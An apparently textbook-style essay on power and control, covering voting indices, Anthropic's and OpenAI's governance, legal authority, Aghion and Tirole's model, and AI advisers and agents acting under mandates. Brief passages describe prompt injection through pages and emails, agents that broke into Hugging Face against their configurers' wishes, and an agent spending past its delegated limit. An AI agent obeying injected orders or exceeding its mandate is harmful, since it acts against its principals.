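The foreman's crew owns no part of the machine but can make trouble for its owners. In *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales (1998) explain this through *access*, which they define as the ability to use or work with a critical resource. Someone with access can learn skills that fit the resource and later threaten to take those skills elsewhere.

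Suppose the crew has spent a year learning the machine's habits and now cuts 20 metres a day, while a new crew would cut 8. If the crew leaves, the contractor loses 12 metres a day, and the crew can bargain over that loss. The crew has this power only because it has learned the machine, whereas an owner can bargain over the machine whether or not he has learned anything about it. This is why Rajan and Zingales think access can sometimes motivate people better than part-ownership would.

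The contractor can reduce the crew's power by training a second crew. Each crew could then replace the other, so neither could do the contractor much harm by leaving. Whoever grants access therefore also decides how many rivals each user has.

### Why a stake is not a share of control

A shareholder's control over a company may not be proportional to their share of the votes. Suppose three people hold 49, 49 and 2 per cent of the votes, and decisions require more than half. No one can win alone, but any two can win together, so all three have equal voting power.

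Now one of the large holders buys the small holder's 2 per cent. With 51 per cent, she can decide any majority vote alone. The other large holder still has 49 per cent, but he can no longer change the result.

Political scientists and mathematicians measure this with *voting power indices*. One of the best known, the Banzhaf index, counts a member's swings, which are the groups that would win with that member and lose without it. In the first company, each holder has two of the six swings. In the second, the majority holder has all the swings.

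The Council of the European Economic Community provides the classic example of a vote worth nothing. In 1958 France, West Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could never decide the result, and the proof is short:

1. Luxembourg's vote changes the result only if the other supporters have fewer than 12 votes without it and at least 12 with it.
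2. Since Luxembourg has 1 vote, the other supporters must have exactly 11.
3. Every other member has an even number of votes, so the other supporters' total is always even.
4. Eleven is odd, so the situation never arises.

Luxembourg had nearly 6 per cent of the votes and no voting power, while Belgium, with twice Luxembourg's votes, could change the outcome in three cases for every five in which France could. These figures depend on the exact voting rule. For decisions that did not start from a Commission proposal, the treaty required 12 votes from at least four members. The three large countries had 12 votes between them but needed a fourth member, so Luxembourg could change the outcome by joining them. It could also block any decision that required unanimity.

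An index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but among real voters some combinations are more likely than others. Peter Morriss attacked most applications of the indices, and one of the people he criticised wrote in *On Keeping Touch with Reality and Failing to be Befuddled by Mathematics* (1996) that he seemed to be calling the users fools. The standard indices also ignore the order of voting. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, mentions studies of American state supreme courts, where decisions went with the first voters more often when the judges voted in order of seniority than when they voted in reverse or random order. The indices are most reliable for showing that a member has no voting power, as with Luxembourg, because a member with no swings cannot change the outcome of the vote whatever the others prefer.

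Shareholders can also have more control than their stake suggests because many others never vote. If one investor holds 30 per cent of a company and only half of the other shares are voted, 65 per cent of the shares take part, so she needs the votes of just over another 2.5 per cent of the company's shares for a majority. Owners can also gain control by stacking companies. Somebody with 51 per cent of a holding company that owns 51 per cent of an operating company controls the operating company but has a claim on only about 26 per cent of its profits. Berle and Means counted such pyramids among the legal devices for controlling a company without owning most of it.

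### Holding, renting and copying an AI model

Someone can copy an AI model's weights without depriving the current holder of them, so it is much harder to keep others from using the weights than to keep them from using a boring machine. The answers to the five questions depend on whether a developer keeps the weights private, a customer pays to use them remotely, or a user has downloaded an *open-weight* model, one whose weights the developer has published.

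| Question | Developer with private weights | Customer who rents access | User of an open-weight copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | The developer, mainly through trade-secret law (copyright in weights is unsettled) | None, only a contract | A licence from the developer |
| Use | The developer decides | The customer decides, within the developer's terms and filters | The user decides, and can retrain the model or remove its safeguards |
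| Income | Fees from customers | Sales of the customer's own product | Sales, unless the licence limits them |
| Exclusion | The developer can exclude everyone while the weights stay secret | The customer can exclude people only from its own product | The user can exclude people only from this copy |
| Withdrawal | Whoever supplies the computers | The developer, or a cloud company that resells access | Whoever supplies the computers |

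A customer who rents access to a model sends text to the developer's machines and gets text back. The weights stay on those machines, so the customer keeps no copy of the model when the contract ends, and the developer can meanwhile change the model, raise the price or close the account. A developer that publishes the weights loses these powers over existing copies. Meta's licence for its open-weight model Llama 2 (2023) required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Meta could sue a company that ignored this but could not switch off the company's copy. Earlier that year, Meta had shared the first LLaMA model only with approved researchers, but within about a week somebody put the weights on a file-sharing network, and Meta could no longer exclude others from using them, whatever legal title it still had.

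Dahl's difference between two probabilities shows how much an open copy can reduce a developer's power over an outcome. Suppose a translation company rents a model, and its service will work on 1 March with probability 0.99 if the developer maintains access and 0.05 if the developer withdraws it. The developer's choice therefore changes the probability by 0.94. If the company has an open-weight copy tested and ready on its own computers, the service would work with probability 0.90 even after a withdrawal, so the same choice changes the probability by only 0.09, although the developer's title and contract are the same. If the open model translates badly, the definition of the outcome should specify how good the service has to be.

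A copy still needs hardware. A user who runs it on rented chips depends on the rental company, but can move the file to another provider if that company refuses to continue.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so the next step in tracing Claude is to find out who controls the company. In the initial public offering that closed on 20 November 2026, as Anthropic (2026) announced, investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. All were Class A shares, one of five classes of common stock in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026):

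| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company that the co-founders own, Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

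The scattered shareholders Berle and Means described could have removed the managers by uniting, but Anthropic's public shareholders could not outvote Founder LLC even if they were unanimous. Issuing new stock would not dilute Founder LLC's vote, because the weight of the single Class F share adjusts to stay at 50.1 per cent, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

Seven co-founders belong to Founder LLC, with one vote each. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can direct the 50.1 per cent, although Libnanews adds that some decisions need more than a simple majority. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, cannot direct it alone. The seven founders' individual holdings in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, worth about $141 billion at the offer price, or roughly 13 per cent of the company. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50,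 breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google each had stakes worth more than $100 billion, so together they have a larger stake than the founders but far less control.

The founders, through Founder LLC, hold a majority of the shareholder vote, but shareholders elect only three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects the other four. Anthropic originally planned for the trustees to elect one of five directors at first and three later, depending on time or fundraising, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

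Suppose the stated outcome is that Anthropic has a new chief executive by the summer. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust has no direct power to dismiss one. It would need four of the seven directors to vote for a change, and might have to replace some of its current appointees to get those votes. But directors are not bound to follow the trust's instructions. They owe duties to the company, and under the law for public benefit corporations they must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and its stated public purpose. If the trust's appointees disagree, it has no majority on that question.

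An appointment right also has no effect until someone uses it. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by loops (2026), a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, lists the board as it stood in early October, before the offering. The trust had filled only three of its four seats, and shareholders had elected three directors, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. If the two groups had disagreed, the vote would have been tied, and the company's rules let Dario Amodei, as chief executive, break ties. The empty seat therefore left the trust without the majority it was entitled to appoint, and gave him the deciding vote even on decisions where the trust might have wanted to overrule him.

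It is harder to establish whether anyone can overrule the trust. In the company's certificate of incorporation as it stood then, loops found no way for shareholders to do so, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. After the prospectus appeared, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust only if the employees join them. His reading would fit the Class E shares, which give employees a vote on limited matters, and the filing's cautious statement that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors. Mowshowitz also expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

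The arrangement can also expire. According to Libnanews, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without payment. The Class A holders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not elect. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. This would slow any investor who tried to replace the board.

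Anthropic also depends on other companies in ways that shareholdings do not show. It has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal. Alongside the public offering, it sold about $26 billion of non-voting Class N shares to companies including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, as NTV's *Anthropic'ten ilk halka arzda 1 milyar 127 milyon hisse satışı* (2026) reports. These shares give the buyers a claim on profits but no say in the board. Any influence they have comes from the chips and data centres they make or run, which Anthropic could not quickly replace. Their contracts limit how they can use that influence, and they would lose a very large customer if they withdrew.

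### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI has not had to disclose as much. It submitted a draft prospectus confidentially in June 2026, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026). Deutschlandfunk's *Anthropic überflügelt bei Börsengang SpaceX-Erlös* (2026) reports that the company later put off its public offering until 2027, citing growing doubts about the safety of AI models, among other reasons.

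OpenAI described its ownership in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation named OpenAI Group. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 per cent of it, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47. Selling new shares dilutes all of these stakes, but control of the board does not depend on them. The Foundation appoints every director and can replace them at any time, whereas Microsoft had no such right despite its slightly larger stake.

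Under OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, a safety committee of the Foundation can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds. So on paper the Foundation can overrule the company by changing its directors or by stopping a release, though the crisis of November 2023 raised the question of whether people will go along with such a decision.

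The Foundation has no shareholders, and its directors choose their successors. In October 2025 all of them except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chaired the safety committee, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. The Foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but this overlap weakens that check because its directors would mostly be dismissing themselves.

Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology was more valuable than its votes. An October 2025 agreement gave it rights to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, so it could keep building on them even if it disagreed with every director. Neither company's structure binds a government, which may be able to override owners, directors and trustees by lawful order.

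### Are resources power?

Amazon's enormous stake in Anthropic cannot win a shareholder vote, while a share with no claim on profits can win nearly all of them. Such cases show why it is a mistake to treat power as the same thing as the resources behind it, which Morriss calls the *vehicle fallacy*. The term draws on the philosopher Anthony Kenny, who distinguished a power from its vehicle. Whisky can make people drunk because it contains alcohol, but the alcohol is an ingredient, not the capacity to intoxicate. Similarly, counting an actor's money, shares or soldiers measures the resources behind its power rather than the power itself.

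Dowding replies that there is no fallacy if we measure resources relationally, that is, against what other people have. In his example, the power of money is relative to its distribution. Suppose one crane is free in February and its owner will hire it out to the highest bidder. The businessman, who has $50,000, gets the crane if the contractor can bid only $40,000, but not if it can bid $60,000. To predict the result, we have to compare his money with what the other bidder has. Similarly, the 49 per cent holding carries a third of the voting power or none, depending on who owns the rest.

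Dowding argues that strategy is therefore part of the concept of power, since what a resource can do depends on what others might do with theirs. He also suggests that if relational resources amount to power, Amartya Sen's and Ronald Dworkin's theories of justice are closer than they look. Sen wants to judge equality by what people are able to do and be, and Dworkin by the resources they have.

Dowding's reply works best where fixed rules turn resources into results. Once we know the votes and the majority required, we know that Luxembourg's vote is worthless, and skill can't change that. The reply works less well where people have to turn resources into results themselves. Two bidders with $50,000 each are equal even on a relational measure, but one of them may not know that the crane is for hire. Dowding could count that knowledge as a resource too. But if he also counts persistence, allies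 and a talent for bargaining, the claim that resources are power becomes true by definition, and listing someone's resources is no easier than assessing their power.

Morriss's warning therefore matters most when an assessor is examining money and equipment, and Dowding's matters most when the assessor is examining votes. Even if the businessman has more money than anyone else who wants the crane, he still has to get it to the crane's owner before the owner accepts another bid.

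## Establishing institutional authority and whether it is obeyed

When the safety inspector signs a stop order, the contractor has a new duty to stop the boring machine, although nothing about the machine or the rock has changed. She does not need to have a crane or own the machine to do this. An assessor has to find out whether the law lets her create that duty, and then whether the machine will stop.

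### How a signature changes what others may do

In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld separated several legal relations that lawyers had been lumping together as "rights". One of them is the *legal power*, the ability to change somebody's legal position. A person whose position the holder can change has a *liability*, while someone beyond the holder's power has an *immunity*. If an inspector can order a contractor to stop digging, the contractor is free to dig until she signs the order, but has a liability to lose that freedom. If her statute covers only danger to life, the contractor has an immunity from her on everything else, so a letter from her demanding quieter work does not change the contractor's legal position.

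A person can have a legal power without being free to use it. In one of Hohfeld's examples, a landowner has promised one person not to sell his land to another. If he sells anyway, he breaks the promise, but the buyer still gets the land. Similarly, if an inspector's chief has told her to sign nothing before an election, she disobeys by signing an order, but the order may still bind the contractor. An assessor who asks only whether she is allowed to sign could miss that she may have this power.

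A stop order cannot physically halt a machine, so it must work through people. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, the philosopher John Searle contrasts objects that work because of their physical structure, such as a knife, with objects like a banknote, which works only because people accept it as money. He calls the banknote's function a *status function*. The rules behind status functions have the form "X counts as Y in context C", and one rule can build on another. Certain noises count as a sentence, the sentence counts as a promise, and the promise may count as a contract. Similarly, the inspector's ink counts as a signature, a signature on the right form counts as a stop order, and a stop order puts a contractor working in the city under a duty to stop. If she uses the wrong form, or her appointment has lapsed, her signature does not count as a stop order.

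In *What Is an Institution?*, Searle (2007) defines an institution as any collectively accepted system of rules that lets people create facts of this kind. His reply to two critics, *Status functions and institutional facts*, distinguishes an institution, such as private property, from the facts within it, such as the fact that a particular car is mine. The contractor could accept that the city has an inspectorate and still deny that this woman is its inspector.

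Institutional authority does not always require formal rules. Searle imagines a group that puts off every decision until Sally arrives, which makes her the boss although nobody appointed her. No organisation chart would show her position, so an assessor would have to watch the group or ask its members.

Searle also holds that political power comes from below even when officials exercise it from above, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Invisible Geography of Power* reports. In *Language, Social Ontology and Political Power* he treats political institutions as a special case of institutions in general. This account explains the inspector's authority better than it explains the authority of the state that employs her. No higher institution gives a state its status, and other governments recognise its borders partly because its army can defend them.

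### Prevailing and being obeyed

Max Weber defined power as the chance of carrying out one's will despite resistance, which covers the inspector who sends in the police. He used another term, *Herrschaft*, usually translated as "domination" or "imperative control", for the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. That covers the inspector who only needs to send a letter.

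The inspector's order had a 0.85 chance of halting the boring for February. That figure would follow if the contractor had a 0.70 probability of obeying at once and, if it refused, a court or the police had a 0.50 probability of stopping it in time, since 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.85. Estimating these probabilities separately is useful because different events change them. A rumour that the inspector takes bribes would make the contractor less likely to obey, while a police strike would make it less likely that a refusal is stopped in time.

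The police and bailiffs who enforce a court's orders must themselves be willing to obey. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that a sultan might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards by their opinion. Chester Barnard, an American telephone executive, developed this point into a theory in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938). He argued that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. That person will accept it only if he understands it, is able to carry it out, and believes it is consistent with the organisation's purpose and, on the whole, compatible with his own interests.

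Barnard thought that each person has a "zone of indifference", a range of orders they will follow without weighing them this way. Herbert Simon later defined authority using a similar range, which he called the "area of acceptance". *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) starts from his definition. The contractor's zone would probably include an order to stop boring for an afternoon, but probably not an order to abandon the tunnel, since that would bankrupt the contractor.

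When the contractor ignores the inspector's order, the order is better described as binding but ineffective, since a court may later fine the contractor for refusing. Barnard's view, taken literally, implies instead that she loses her authority over the contractor whenever it ignores her. His theory explains what makes orders effective, which is a separate question from what makes them valid, the subject of Hohfeld's theory.

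### Legitimate authority

People can also accept an authority they have no good reason to accept. If a man in a high-visibility jacket shouts at the crew to leave the tunnel, they will probably leave, even if he is an impostor. The philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished *de facto* authority, which people recognise in practice, from *legitimate* authority, which they ought to recognise. Under the usual test, from his book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), someone has legitimate authority over people if they would follow the reasons that already apply to them better by obeying than by relying on their own judgement.

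The contractor already has a reason to keep its crew from being buried. If it tends to underestimate risks because delays cost it money, it would act on that reason better by obeying the inspector than by deciding for itself. Raz adds that a legitimate order replaces the contractor's own weighing of the risks rather than adding one more consideration to it.

On this account, an official can have legitimate authority over one person but not another. Raz's example is an expert pharmacologist, who may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety. A contractor whose engineers understood the ground better than the inspectorate could make a similar claim, although the inspector's order would still be legally valid.

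Critics such as Stephen Darwall object that being worth following does not give anyone a right to command. For example, the contractor would do better to follow the geologist on questions of rock than anyone else in the city, yet it seems wrong to say that she can give the contractor orders. Raz can answer that political authority usually has to coordinate many people, which requires someone they already recognise. That helps explain why the inspector has authority and the geologist does not, but it also makes legitimacy depend partly on acceptance.

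For forecasting obedience, people's beliefs about an authority's legitimacy matter more than whether it meets Raz's test. A contractor that wrongly believes the inspector is corrupt will resist her as hard as one that believes it correctly.

### Four checks on an office

An assessor can trace the right from the statute that creates it to the office that holds it, and then to the person in that office. An inspector appointed by the wrong committee lacks that right even if the statute is valid.

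The next step is to establish the authority's scope, which covers subject, place, time and form. The inspector may be able to close a work face for 28 days but not the whole site, and may have to inspect the face in person first. A 28-day closure is long enough for the stated outcome, that the machine cuts no rock in February, except in a leap year, when she would need a second order for the last day.

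Then the assessor should ask who can revoke the right or undo its use, and how quickly. A judge might suspend the order within days, the chief inspector might withdraw it in an hour, and the council might need a year to change the law. The judge and the chief inspector matter here because they can act soon enough to affect the outcome in February. The assessor should list the chief inspector as an actor even if he has never overruled anyone.

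Finally, the assessor should list everyone who must comply for the outcome to occur, and mark whom the order binds. If it binds only the named contractor, a subcontractor might keep digging until a second order arrives. Past compliance is useful evidence about what these people will do, but it can mislead. An inspector who signs only when she expects obedience will have a perfect record, but that record is weak evidence of whether people would obey an order she has been afraid to sign.

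### The OpenAI board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Four of the six directors made the decision. The other two were Altman and the chair, Greg Brockman. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only just before the public did.

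Altman's dismissal took effect at once. The board named an interim successor, then a different one two days later. On 20 November Microsoft said that it would hire Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of about 770 employees soon signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board.

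The directors had the right to dismiss Altman. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events for OpenAI and, according to the company's summary, concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Their difficulty was getting the employees to comply. The employees had no vote, but the company could not continue without them. Two of Barnard's four conditions failed because many employees saw no connection between the dismissal and OpenAI's purpose, and the dismissal put in doubt a planned share sale that would have made some of them rich.

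Refusal also becomes easier as others refuse. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that a small change in how many others one person waits for can decide whether a whole group acts. Among 100 employees, one might sign a letter unprompted, another once there is one signature, a third once there are two, and so on up to 99. All 100 would then sign. But if the employee waiting for one signature waited for two instead, only the first employee would sign. Nobody knows how many signatures each OpenAI employee was waiting for, but Microsoft's offer must have lowered the number, because it gave people somewhere to go together.

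The board could ensure that Altman was not chief executive on 18 November, but not that OpenAI would be working normally under someone else at the end of the month. The directors could lawfully have held out and presided over a nearly empty company, which gave them bargaining power. Altman and Brockman returned without their board seats, one of the four directors stayed, and Altman accepted an investigation.

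### Aghion and Tirole's model

The board's decision failed because people would not go along with it. A superior whom everyone obeys can also lose control if she does not know enough to choose. Aghion and Tirole call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*, and their model shows how a subordinate can gain real authority while the superior keeps formal authority.

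Suppose a chief inspector must approve a plan for making the tunnel safe, and her deputy looks for one. Several plans are possible, and they look alike until somebody studies them. At least one is so bad that a person who hasn't studied them would rather do nothing than pick at random. The chief's favourite plan is worth B to her, and the deputy's favourite is worth b to him, perhaps because it is less work or looks good on his record. On average, she gets αB if his favourite goes ahead, and he gets βb if hers does. The numbers α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how closely their interests agree.

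She learns what all the plans are worth with probability E, at a cost G(E) in time and effort. He learns it with probability e, at a cost g(e). If she is informed, she picks her favourite. If only he is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, since αB is better than nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Their expected payoffs are:

Chief = E·B + (1 − E)·e·αB − G(E)

Deputy = E·βb + (1 − E)·e·b − g(e)

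The deputy's proposal therefore decides the matter with probability (1 − E)e. With E = 0.6 and e = 0.5, that is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 per cent. If the chief becomes so overloaded that E falls to 0.1, and the deputy responds by working harder, raising e to 0.9, the probability rises to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, even though the deputy's formal rights have not changed.

| | Chief's favourite | Deputy's favourite | No plan |
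|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.6, e = 0.5 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| E = 0.1, e = 0.9 | 10% | 81% | 9% |

An overloaded chief loses control, but the tunnel is more likely to get some plan. Whether she is worse off depends on α. If α is 0.7, her expected benefit falls from 0.74B to about 0.67B, not counting the effort she saves. If α is above about 0.82, she is better off even without counting that effort.

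### Initiative against control

The deputy works harder in the second case because his work is less likely to be wasted. In the model, he investigates until his marginal cost of effort equals (1 − E)b, so he does less the more she investigates. She investigates until her marginal cost equals (1 − αe)B, so she does less when he is well informed or shares her aims.

She could also give him the formal right, so that he decides whenever he is informed and she decides only when he is not:

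Chief = e·αB + (1 − e)·E·B − G(E)

Deputy = e·b + (1 − e)·E·βb − g(e)

His marginal gain from effort is now (1 − βE)b, which is larger than before because she can no longer overrule him. To see what she gains and loses, let B and b both equal 1, and let the costs be E² and e². Solving for the effort each would choose gives:

| Agreement (α = β) | Who has the formal right | E | e | Chief's payoff |
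|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Chief | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.327 |
| 0.5 | Deputy | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.296 |
| 0.9 | Chief | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.416 |
| 0.9 | Deputy | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.423 |

She should keep the right when their interests agree only halfway, but she does slightly better by giving it away when their interests nearly coincide, because the extra initiative is worth more than the control she loses.

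For an assessor, the most useful result may be that formal authority matters only when both people are informed. If only one is informed, that person gets their way regardless of who holds the right to decide. If neither person's effort changes, transferring that right from the chief to the deputy can change the decision in at most E × e of cases, which is 30 per cent in the first example and 9 per cent in the second. In the overloaded office, an assessor who studied only the statute would therefore miss the factors that matter more.

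Aghion and Tirole identify several other conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority. When a decision is urgent, the superior has to approve a proposal before she can check it. Paying the subordinate for results makes him work harder and gives her less reason to supervise him. If there are several superiors, each may leave the checking to the others, although rivals may check more closely. In the model, a superior who chooses how many subordinates to have takes on more than she can supervise well, because being overloaded makes her promise not to interfere believable. A promise to spend her time on something else would not be believable, because she could easily break it.

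The subordinate can also affect E. Suppose the deputy has notes that would help the chief investigate. He can expect βb if she becomes informed and eb if she doesn't. He will therefore withhold the notes when β is less than e, that is, when he expects to get his own way and doesn't much like what she would choose. He may then be causing her ignorance, and an assessor who treats it as fixed will miss one of the ways he has power.

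In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior always approves her deputy's plan, because any plan he would propose is at least harmless to her. That result would be weaker in many offices. Aghion and Tirole point out in a note that if the deputy might prefer a plan that would hurt her, she can refuse to sign until he proves that his plan is not the harmful one, so even an uninformed official with a veto can make others produce evidence.

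Personnel records don't show E and e. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, looking at who benefits from the decisions, and observing whose favour people inside the organisation seek. They warn that counting overrulings misses the proposals that subordinates never made because they expected a refusal.

### Authority on loan

In this model, a chief who gives her deputy the formal right to decide cannot take it back. In *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999), the economists George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy argue that such permanent transfers are rare inside a firm. The boss can nearly always overturn a decision, so a subordinate has the right to decide only while the boss allows it. The boss can promise not to interfere, but no court will enforce the promise, so it lasts only while she has more to lose by breaking it than by keeping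 it.

Suppose the chief could save her department $200,000 today by overruling the deputy, but he and his colleagues would then stop looking for good plans, which would cost the department $50,000 a year starting next year. If she values each year at 90 per cent of the one before, the future loss amounts to 0.9/(1 − 0.9) × $50,000 = $450,000 for her, so she keeps her promise. If she expects to leave soon and values each year at 75 per cent of the one before, the loss amounts to only $150,000, so she breaks the promise.

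Informal authority is therefore weakest when the stakes are unusually high or the boss is about to leave. A deputy whose chief has not overruled him in ten years may have decided hundreds of small matters but have no say over the most important one. Aghion and Tirole distinguish a superior who knowingly holds back in this way from one who approves proposals because she cannot judge them. Their records look the same, but the first could intervene immediately, while the second would have to learn the subject first.

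### Officials who rely on AI advice

An AI system that reads the tunnel's sensors and recommends when to stop work could replace the deputy. If the inspector can form her own view in one case in ten, and the system makes a recommendation in nine cases out of ten, the formula again gives 81 per cent. Overload and urgency have the same effect as with a human deputy, and the inspector has the same reason to approve recommendations she cannot check.

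The other half of the model applies less well to an AI adviser. A deputy whose chief overrules him may stop trying, but an AI system does not normally analyse sensor data less thoroughly because an inspector rejected its last ten recommendations. The inspector can therefore check its advice as often as she has time for, without the loss of initiative she would risk with a deputy. The company that sells the system might lose interest in improving it if customers ignored its advice, but that effect is slower and weaker. This is a reason to expect officials to keep more control over an AI adviser than over a person, provided they spend their time checking it.

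The model also assumes that an informed subordinate is right about what each plan is worth. An AI system can confidently recommend the wrong plan, so e must represent the chance that it produces advice the official will accept, and approving that advice may be a mistake. E and e are also not independent if the official informs herself by reading the system's summary. She then feels informed in every case, although her opinion comes from the adviser she is supposed to be checking. A second system from another supplier might help, but much less if both were trained on the same data.

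To measure how much real authority the system has, the office could apply Dahl's difference between two probabilities. It could withhold the advice in a random sample of cases, or have her record a decision before she sees the advice, and compare the results. Counting how often she departs from the advice would not be enough, because she might have made many of the same decisions without it. If she follows it in 95 cases out of 100 but would have decided 90 of those the same way anyway, the advice changed only five decisions.

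Law can limit how far an official may rely on such advice. The European Union's data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this to SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions and that it only supplied a number. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It therefore looked beyond the lender's formal right to decide and considered who was actually deciding.

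### AI agents with a mandate

Some AI systems act as well as advise. If the contractor's agent orders cutting discs, the assessor needs to know on whose authority it does so. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, September 2026), a theoretical paper, answers this with the *mandate*, a record of what an agent may do on somebody's behalf. That person, the *principal*, creates the mandate and can revoke it. An agent with a mandate is *delegated*, and one over which nobody retains such authority is *autonomous*. A self-driving car counts as delegated if its owner chooses the destination and can override the trip, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale gives such a car a high grade for autonomy.

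Dias Ferreira keeps the mandate separate from ownership. An agent can have an owner and no mandate, and different parties can hold the two powers, as when a software company runs an agent for the contractor. The contractor can end the agent's right to order discs on its behalf, though the agent may keep running. Being able to shut the agent down does not entitle the software company to order discs in the contractor's name. The paper uses "ownership" to cover both control and legal title, so an assessor still has to separate control from title.

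An agent that passes work to another can pass on some or all of its own authority, but no more. If the contractor lets its agent spend $50,000 and the agent gives a second agent $10,000 of that, the second is not authorized to spend $20,000. Where several parties set firm limits, the agent may do only what all of them permit. These are rules for designing systems, and systems don't always follow them. If the second agent has a password that works for payments of $200,000, it may be able to make one despite its $10,000 limit.

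Dias Ferreira also distinguishes instructions from information. Text counts as an instruction only if it comes from an authenticated source with authority over the agent, tells the agent to act, and applies now. A web page that reads "pay this invoice immediately" is at most evidence, perhaps of fraud. Existing models do not reliably make this distinction. Attackers with no authority over an agent exploit this weakness by hiding orders in pages and emails, which the agent may follow.

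### Whoever configures the agent

A principal's mandate has no effect on an agent until somebody turns it into settings. Shariff (2026) argues in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, an August preprint, that power in an organisation now moves to the people who do this. People have ambitions of their own, which is one reason why a formal right to command them does not guarantee obedience. Shariff argues that an agent has no ambitions, and so is a perfect instrument for whoever decides its objective, its permissions, and which records it consults to check those permissions.

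The argument is plausible for ordinary settings. Suppose a company's policy lets the treasurer pay invoices of up to $500 and requires a department head's consent for larger ones. If an engineer gives the payment agent a limit of $5,000, the department heads lose their say over invoices between $500 and $5,000, although nobody has changed the policy. Shariff proposes to detect such gaps by comparing the approver named in the policy with the person or system that actually decided, but has not yet tested the method in any organisation.

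Its premise is too strong, however. The people who configured the agents that broke into Hugging Face had not asked for the break-in and had tried to prevent it. How much influence a person gains by configuring an agent depends on how reliably the agent keeps to its settings. The person who configures it may also have little freedom. The engineer's manager can have the limit changed back, and the developer of the underlying model has already settled much of what the engineer cannot change.

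Aghion and Tirole's model helps judge how much real authority the engineer has. The manager can overrule the engineer's settings only if she understands them, so a manager who never looks at them has left the choice to the engineer. Shariff recommends that an independent body audit whoever controls the design of agents, and admits a professional interest in the kind of executive post this would limit.

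Settings can also determine which risks an official hears about. Suppose the city's system warns the inspector only when it estimates the chance of a collapse at above 20 per cent, and the supplier's engineer chose that figure. She gets no warning about a site with a 15 per cent chance of collapsing, so she has no occasion to use her legal power there. To find out how much the engineer's choice matters, an assessor could rerun last year's sensor data with a threshold of 10 per cent and count how many more warnings the inspector would have received. She may well have the authority to demand the lower threshold, but she has to be told that a threshold exists before she can use that authority.

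## Combining the four dimensions

The businessman can get the boring machine out of the tunnel in February only if he has title to it, somebody has noticed the early-return clause, and a crew with a crane is available. Someone who only wants the machine to stand idle has more options, because either a stop order or buying up every cutting disc that fits would be enough. The dimensions combine differently for the two outcomes, so an assessor has to work out how an outcome comes about before comparing the actors who might change it.

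### Why one total misleads

A *power profile* describes one actor on all four dimensions for one stated outcome. Suppose an assessor rates each dimension from 1 to 10, in the order cognitive capability, effective agency, ownership and institutional authority. A brilliant, tireless engineer with no property and no office gets (9, 9, 1, 1). A middling councillor with some money gets (5, 5, 5, 5). Which of them comes out ahead depends on the rule for combining the ratings:

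| Rule | Engineer | Councillor | When the rule fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 20 | 20 | Each dimension adds something by itself |
| Product | 81 | 625 | Every dimension is necessary, and more of any of them helps |
| Minimum | 1 | 5 | The weakest dimension sets the limit |
| Maximum | 9 | 5 | Any one dimension is enough |

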